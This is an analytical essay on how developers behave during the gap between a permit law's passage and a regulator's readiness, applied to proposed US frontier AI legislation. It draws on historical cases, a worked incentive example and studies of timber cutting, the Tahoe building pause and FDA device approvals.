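The first of these, which Trahan and Obernolte released in early June, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's federal model testing as voluntary. If the three years ran from enactment and the new federal office needed 18 months to become ready, state laws on model development would be blocked for 18 months before the federal system was ready. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would have canceled so much state law. The sponsors narrowed the preemption within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion forum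 LessWrong.

The Senate draft that Reuters described in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The risk of a regulatory gap depends on whether the government could use its blocking power on the day the state laws lapsed.

Anthropic's draft posed the greatest risk because it would have removed a remedy as well as duties. State courts and legislatures could not have suspended a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and the federal department would have been new to bringing such cases. After the criticism, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

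By December the politics had changed. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force, so a delay in setting up the federal regulator would no longer leave California without one. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their proposal as a floor that states can build on. This arrangement protects the public during a delay only in states that have acted, and it subjects companies to more than one set of rules, which supporters of preemption wanted to avoid.

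### Staff and money

Meeting any of these dates requires people to do the work. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* reports that the office in Trump's June order had no funding without approval from Congress. The Great American AI Act would have provided $300 million for it, but the sponsors dropped that money in July. The first FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary, a post it creates in one line of its definitions. It contains no budget and no special power to hire experts at higher pay. Its one fee covers only the cost of registering large developers.

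That office would have started with no staff and had 180 days to write its three main sets of rules and open its reporting channels. CAISI was not in a strong position to help, since Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had recently left. The Commerce Secretary could have saved some months by appointing the Under Secretary without waiting for the Senate, but one official cannot review incident reports, license evaluators and advise on emergency orders at the same time.

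A frontier AI regulator would have an easier task than most new regulators because it would oversee few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government could test models itself, faster and more independently than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private verifiers.

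Government testing would depend more on federal hiring. A few dozen good evaluators might be enough for five companies, but those companies also want to hire them and can pay far more than a normal government salary. The FDA's slow start with tobacco, despite ample fees, suggests that money would not be enough without the power to hire quickly and pay well. Charging the developers the full cost of review would at least provide the money. Five companies that have each spent billions on AI could pay for a review office many times the size of CAISI, but the July bill would have charged them only for keeping a list of their names and addresses.

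## When developers rush, wait, move or break the rule

Congress cannot know how AI companies would behave between the start of a permit law and the day a regulator can apply it. Eight past or current gaps of this kind give some idea of the range of possible behavior. The table splits genetic engineering and self-driving vehicles by place because the rules differed between places.

| Case | Default | Main device | Length of gap | What ended it | What developers did |
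|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, existing US sites | Permissive | Application shield | 26 months for landfills, from November 1980 | Permit standards, though many sites kept the shield for years longer | Filed a short form and stayed open; many broke the interim rules |
| E-cigarettes, US | Prohibitive in law, permissive in practice | Non-enforcement | About 5 years, from August 2016 | A court's filing deadline, then final rules on applications | Kept selling, and mostly filed when a judge set a date |
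| Gene splicing, US laboratories | Prohibitive by agreement | Voluntary pause | 7 months to the Asilomar meeting, 23 to the NIH guidelines | Scientists' own rules, then NIH's | Waited |
| Modified crops, EU | Prohibitive in effect | Refusal to decide | About 5½ years, to May 2004 | Labeling and tracing rules | Waited, while exporting countries went to the WTO |
| Modified soy, Brazil | Prohibitive | Court injunction | Almost 7 years, to March 2005 | A new statute | Farmers planted smuggled seed |
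| Commercial drones, US | Prohibitive | Case-by-case exemption, from 2014 | 9½ years, to August 2016 | A general rule | Thousands applied, some flew illegally, and a few large firms tested abroad |
| Driverless cars, California | Prohibitive | None | 3½ years, to April 2018 | Late rules | Waymo went to Arizona; most others were not ready |
| Driverless vehicles, Texas | Permissive | Ban delayed until after the rules | Under 8 months, from September 2025 | New rules | Kept operating, then registered |
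| Robotaxis, Great Britain | Prohibitive in effect | Capped pilot | About 3 years planned | Not over | Announced pilot services |
| Chatbots, China | Prohibitive in practice | Case-by-case approval | Under 5 months from the draft rules | First approvals, August 2023 | Waited, and ran invitation-only tests |
| High-risk AI, EU | Permissive | Postponement and legacy exemption | 40 months planned, from August 2024 | A fixed date, December 2027 | Lobbied for the delay |
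| Frontier AI, US | Disputed | Voluntary review, with export controls in reserve | Since June 2026, on the critics' reading | Not over | Held back a release on request, and proposed bills |

Prohibitive defaults held for chatbots in China but not for soy in Brazil. Brazil had thousands of soy farmers, who could grow banned seed in an ordinary-looking field and profited every season they did. China's first chatbot developers were a handful of well-known companies that depended on the same regulator for everything else they published online. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 were also few, and many relied on a single funder, so their pause held without a law. A ban seems to hold when developers are few, easy to see and likely to need the regulator's goodwill later.

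These cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. People study the gaps that caused lawsuits, deaths or scandals, while a gap that closed without incident after four months leaves little record. Governments also tend to forbid what frightens them and tolerate what is already on sale, so differences between the permissive and prohibitive rows partly reflect differences between activities, such as landfills and gene splicing. Enforcement varied too. California could cancel the registrations of 16 Uber cars within a week, while Brazil's government ignored its ban for years. For most rows, nobody counted the outcomes that matter most, such as illegal flights or firms that gave up.

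Economic studies of narrower questions avoid some of these problems because they compare hundreds of similar developers under one law. A worked example of what a developer stands to gain makes these studies easier to follow.

### An 18-month gap in numbers

Suppose a new product would earn its developer $10 million a month during an 18-month gap. Launching it untested would cause an expected $120 million of harm to other people. Testing it for six months first would cut that to $30 million but leave only 12 months of sales in the gap. Courts make the developer pay a quarter of any harm. The table counts the developer's earnings as the whole benefit to society.

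| $ million | Launch now | Test first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| Developer's share of the harm | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| **Developer's gain** | **150** | **112.5** | **0** |
| **Society's gain** | **60** | **90** | **0** |

The developer launches at once, because testing would cost it $60 million in sales and save it only $22.5 million in compensation. Society would do better if the law allowed only tested products. A complete ban would be worse for society than either outcome, since even the untested product does more good than harm.

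Making the developer pay a larger share of the harm would also solve the problem. Testing prevents $90 million of harm at a cost of $60 million in sales, so the developer would choose to test if it had to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* uses a richer model with two competing technologies and also finds that liability after the event beats advance restrictions in most scenarios, though the best choice depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits. In practice, liability is limited because a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

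A legacy exemption makes the rush worse. Suppose the coming law exempts products on sale by the end of month three, and the exemption saves the developer $40 million in later duties. A developer that tests for six months before launching misses the cut-off. Launching now is worth $190 million, against $112.5 million for testing first, so the gain from rushing grows from $37.5 million to $77.5 million. Even full liability would no longer be enough to make the developer test. If the cut-off fell in month seven, a tested product would also qualify, and the exemption would add no reason to rush.

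If the expected harm is instead $400 million without testing and $150 million with it, society loses $220 million from an untested launch and $30 million from a tested one, so a ban becomes the best rule. Without an exemption, the developer would now test voluntarily, because it would earn $82.5 million rather than the $80 million from launching at once. But it would then sell a product that does more harm than good. With the $40 million exemption, it would sell the product without testing it.

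Whether it is better to launch or test first also depends on the length of the gap. If the harm in the first example builds up evenly over the months of sale, an immediate launch is better for society in any gap shorter than about 11 months, because six months of testing uses up too much of it. Testing first is better for society in a longer gap, but the developer, left to itself, would test only if it expected the gap to last more than four and a half years. A legislature that plans for a gap of ten months and gets 18 will therefore have picked the wrong rule, although its reasoning was sound at the time.

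Real regulators would not have these figures. Nobody knows a product's expected harm before it is tested, and earnings are a crude measure of benefit. They leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and they include sales that the product takes from competitors. This makes e-cigarettes a hard case, because much of their value comes from replacing cigarettes that their users would otherwise have smoked.

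### Forest owners who cut early

The best evidence that people rush to get ahead of a restriction comes from pine forests in North Carolina. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a protected animal, including by damaging its habitat, but this restricts private landowners only once the animal lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, nests in old pines. An owner whose old pines have no woodpeckers can cut them all down, but loses much of that freedom if a pair moves in from a neighbor's forest. The owner is in much the same position as a developer before a cut-off date.

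Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the choice in a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that woodpeckers arrive and officials find them, *L* the income that the owner would then lose, and *C* the cost of cutting the trees before the best time. The owner gains from cutting early if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Estimates of the timber income lost by protecting one woodpecker colony ran from $30,000 to $200,000. At the top of that range, an owner who sees a 10 percent chance of restrictions would gain on average by cutting early if doing so costs less than $20,000.

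To test this, Lueck and Michael used Forest Service data on 1,199 randomly chosen private plots, which surveyors visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot, since the birds can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They also allowed for the age, species and value of the trees. The owner of a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting it between the surveys. With 171 colonies, typical of the birds' main area, the chance was 50.9 percent. The trees cut in that area were also about three years younger, on average, than those cut where the birds were scarce. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners made large changes while most made none.

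The effect on each owner is modest, but the combined effect on a rare bird is large. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of suitable forest, which might have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The recovery goal for a single population was 500 colonies.

The study found no statistically significant effect from the number of colonies within five miles, perhaps because some owners that close already had woodpeckers and could not cut. The Act also saved some habitat by stopping those owners, and Lueck and Michael could not tell whether it saved more than it destroyed. The study covers only one species in one state. But Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the woodpeckers' habitat were more likely to cut. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors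 less regulation, counted four studies with similar results. Michael's early analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found the response among industrial landowners but not among other private owners, which suggests that the people who rush are mainly those who calculate whether it pays.

The rush also seems to have faded when the rules softened. In 1992 federal officials drafted guidance that halved the forest an owner had to keep for each colony. From 1995, owners could agree to protect the woodpeckers they already had and face no new restrictions if more arrived. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in data from the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. Other things changed in the same years, so the softer rules may not fully explain the decline. The same study found that restrictions to protect endangered species reduced cutting,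 as Congress had intended, in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the land.

Announcing a planned rule can be enough to start a rush. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area of wetland within a few months in 1999, after the state proposed stricter drainage rules. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that owners of house lots in Boiling Spring Lakes, in the same state, cut down mature pines in 2006 after federal officials began mapping woodpecker habitat there. Officials need notice periods and public comment to write good rules, and both give developers time to act first.

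A fixed cut-off date for a permit law gives developers a stronger reason to rush than forest owners had in the woodpecker case. Forest owners could only guess at the chance of a restriction, while a company that reads the statute knows that the restriction will start and on what day. Acting early can also take very little effort. For example, the maker of a European hiring program needs only one customer before its cut-off.

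### The building pause at Lake Tahoe

A legislature can prevent a rush by stopping everyone while it decides on the rules. In 1981 the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency, which controls development around Lake Tahoe on the border of California and Nevada, halted most building there while it wrote a plan, to protect the clarity of the water. Olson, Cruden and colleagues told the Supreme Court in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* that the agency missed its 12-month deadline for the plan. The halt lasted 32 months. Landowners sued, arguing that the government had taken their property and so had to pay them under the Constitution.

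A trial court agreed and ordered the agency to pay damages, but an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2002. The majority, quoted in Dumas's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2003), reasoned that if governments had to compensate owners for every pause, they might hurry their plans or stop using pauses. Owners would then have a reason to build before a plan existed, which would lead to "inefficient and ill-conceived growth".

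The majority did not base this reasoning on data about builders at Lake Tahoe, but evidence from the North Carolina forests and wetlands suggests that it was right about the incentive. In the worked example, a ban that lasted until month seven would have the same effect as the Court's building pause. Nobody could launch by month three to claim the $40 million exemption, and the developer could spend the first six months testing without losing sales.

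A pause may outlast its purpose. According to the planning newsletter CP&DR, the dissenting justices counted the Tahoe delay as nearly six years because other restrictions had followed the first ones, and they would have required compensation. The majority refused to set a time limit, treating the length of a pause as one factor among several, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of any pause longer than a year. By that measure, a court would have questioned most of the prohibitive gaps in the table.

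### Why it can pay to be second

Developers also wait even when they are allowed to apply. The first applicant for a new kind of permit has to find out what the regulator wants, and competitors can learn from the regulator's answers without paying for them.

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured this cost for high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, which the FDA has regulated since 1976. The FDA groups similar devices into categories, and Stern studied 847 approvals in 249 categories, from applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the first competitor to apply after that device was approved. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures and puts the cost of the delay at more than 7 percent of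 the total cost of bringing a device to market. New drugs followed the opposite pattern, with slightly longer reviews for each later drug in a group. Drug companies know what an application must contain, whereas device companies often have to work it out with the FDA.

Stern's evidence suggests that unfamiliar technology doesn't explain the longer wait for the first product in a category. The FDA sometimes opens a new category for a device whose technology it already knows, such as an implanted defibrillator with two electrodes instead of one. Among heart devices, the first product in a category waited five to seven months longer even when the FDA had already approved similar technology in another category. Being first to use a technology made no measurable difference to the wait.

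Written guidance did seem to help. Stern looked at nine categories of heart device for which the FDA published its criteria after it had already approved several products. Later applications in these categories finished about six months (41 percent) sooner, compared with similar devices in categories without guidance. This is the weakest part of the study, because it rests on 64 applications, only 15 of which came after the guidance, and because the FDA chose which categories to write guidance for. Stern also left applications filed after 2007 out of the main sample because only the quickest of them would have finished in time to be counted. The guidance dates from 2008 to 2010, so the same problem may make its effect look larger than it was.

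At the earnings in the worked example, a first applicant that waits 7.2 months longer loses $72 million in sales, and some firms will prefer to let a competitor go first. Small firms can least afford the wait. Firms short of money made up 7 to 17 percent of the first entrants into heart-device categories and 14 to 23 percent of later ones, depending on the definition, but the samples were small and the difference was statistically weak. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) found that after the FDA deregulated certain device types, new technologies became more numerous and better, with the largest increase among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. It covers permanent rules for established devices, so it shows how sensitive small firms are to approval costs but is weak evidence about gaps.

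The FDA had staff, fees and legal powers throughout the period Stern studied. In a gap period the regulator lacks some of these, so the first applicant's extra wait is probably longer. Astraeus, for example, hired a law firm and a former FAA official to win its drone exemption, and hundreds of later applicants got theirs because their petitions resembled earlier ones.

Uncertainty about the eventual rules also makes firms hold back. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* calls this one of the most consistent findings in research on regulation, especially for small firms and irreversible investments. A developer that builds a factory during the gap may find that the final rule requires a different product, a risk the worked example leaves out. Some developers may therefore wait even under a permissive default. Some truck makers were wary of testing in Texas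 before 2017, although no law there stopped them.

### Leaving, or ignoring the ban

In the worked example, a developer that obeys a ban earns nothing during the gap. If it could sell half as much in a neighboring state, with half the harm, it would gain $75 million, less the cost of moving. Under a permissive default it could earn twice that at home, so bans are the main reason for developers to leave.

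Medical devices again have the largest body of evidence, though most of it is self-reported by companies. A Northwestern University survey of more than 350 professionals found that two-thirds of small device companies with new products were getting approval in Europe before the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Process Pushes Innovative Medical Devices Abroad, Survey Shows*. The researchers blamed the FDA, but a firm may also choose Europe first because it has hospitals or investors there.

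Europe has since tightened its own device rules, and manufacturers now complain about delays there. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the research, notes that until 2026 the claim that these delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. A new economic model supports the claim on the grounds that a patent runs from the day of filing, so each month of review uses up a month of protection. Its estimate of how much innovation effort is lost depends on its assumptions. In designing interim rules, where companies actually locate is stronger evidence than what they say about moving. Many California truck developers, for example, kept their engineers in the state and moved only the trucks.

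Breaking a ban can pay better than moving. In the worked example, a developer that ignores the ban for the whole gap gains $150 million. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, only a fine above $1.5 billion would make obeying more profitable on average. Actual fines are far smaller. SkyPan, the most prominent violator of the drone ban, settled for $200,000. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer without a disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day, or about $5.5 million over 18 months.

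In theory, a rule that allows tested products is much easier to enforce than a ban. The developer gains only $37.5 million more by skipping the tests than by obeying, so a quarter of the fine would deter it. But someone still has to check that the tests took place, and a regulator in a gap period may have nobody to do so. The interim groundwater rules at American waste sites required much less of owners than closing would have, but many owners still broke them.

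Large companies also lose more than money when they break a rule. Uber pulled its self-driving cars from San Francisco after a week because the state could cancel their registrations and the cars were easy to spot. Fines matter most for developers the regulator cannot easily see or shut down.

### Who wants the rules finished

A default also influences how soon a gap ends, because it determines who suffers while the gap lasts. Under a permissive default, industry can wait. The people at risk have reason to want rules, but they are often scattered, and many do not know that they are at risk. Health groups needed three years and a lawsuit to get a firm filing deadline for e-cigarettes. Under a prohibitive default, industry has a strong reason to press for rules, but the agency may be in no hurry, because the public blames it for accidents with products it allowed and rarely notices useful products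 that never reached the market.

The clearest evidence that the interim rule affects an agency's speed comes from the FDA's tobacco reviews. Under the same law and for the same kind of report, the FDA resolved almost all the reports on products that had to wait for its ruling, but less than a third of those on products that could stay on the market during review. The large number of reports on the second group that arrived in 2011 explains part of the difference.

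Pressure from blocked companies does not always produce rules on time, though. The ban hurt American drone businesses, which could lobby for rules but could not write them. They pressed hard and Congress set a deadline, but the FAA missed it by almost two years.

Exemptions also affect who lobbies. A law that spares existing products removes the largest companies from the group that wants rules soon. After 1980, existing American landfills could stay open, so only developers planning new sites lost money while the EPA worked on its standards. These developers were probably fewer and less influential than the existing owners, and some had not yet formed a company.

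### Rules that put pressure on the party able to act

Choosing a default because someone will dislike it is an old idea in contract law. When a contract leaves something out, a court has to supply a default term, and the conventional advice was to choose whatever most people would have agreed to. In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would not want, to give that party a reason to raise the matter and settle it in the contract. They called this a *penalty default*.

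One of their examples comes from American sales law. If a contract omits the price, a court will supply a reasonable one. If it omits the quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce the contract, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Few buyers and sellers want a sale of nothing, so the harsh rule makes them write down a number, which they can do far more easily than a judge can later work out how many tons they had in mind.

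A penalty default places the burden of a gap period on whoever is best able to end it. The hammer provisions in the 1984 waste law are the clearest success. Industry knew more than the EPA about how to treat its own waste, so it could supply data as well as press the EPA to move quickly, and the EPA met all five deadlines. By contrast, the European Commission's first plan for postponing the EU's AI duties gave the companies helping to write the standards a reason to delay them.

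Legal scholars have also described the Endangered Species Act as a penalty default. It forbids harm to protected animals but lets officials grant a permit to a landowner who submits a plan for conserving them. To get the permit, the owner has to share what they know about the land. But Lueck and Michael's forest owners could escape the whole system by cutting their trees before woodpeckers arrived, which was often cheaper than planning for the birds. Pressure of this kind works only if the party under pressure can end the gap and has no easier way out, such as moving to Arizona or planting smuggled seed.

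If the agency is causing the delay, the pressure has to be on it. Congress has tried this by withholding part of an agency's budget until it issues a rule. Approval by silence looks similar, but the public bears most of the burden, since the agency suffers only embarrassment unless an unexamined product goes wrong.

The worked example gives a rough measure of how much a penalty default has to achieve. Suppose a ban hurts industry enough to bring the rules forward, and the product is tested and ready to sell when they arrive. Each month of tested sales is worth $7.5 million to society, net of harm. Letting the developer launch untested is worth $60 million over the 18-month gap, or eight months of tested sales. The ban therefore does better only if it shortens the gap by more than eight months, to less than ten. An ordinary statutory deadline brings a federal rule forward by around 100 days,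 so the threat of a ban would have to bring the rules forward by more than twice as much.
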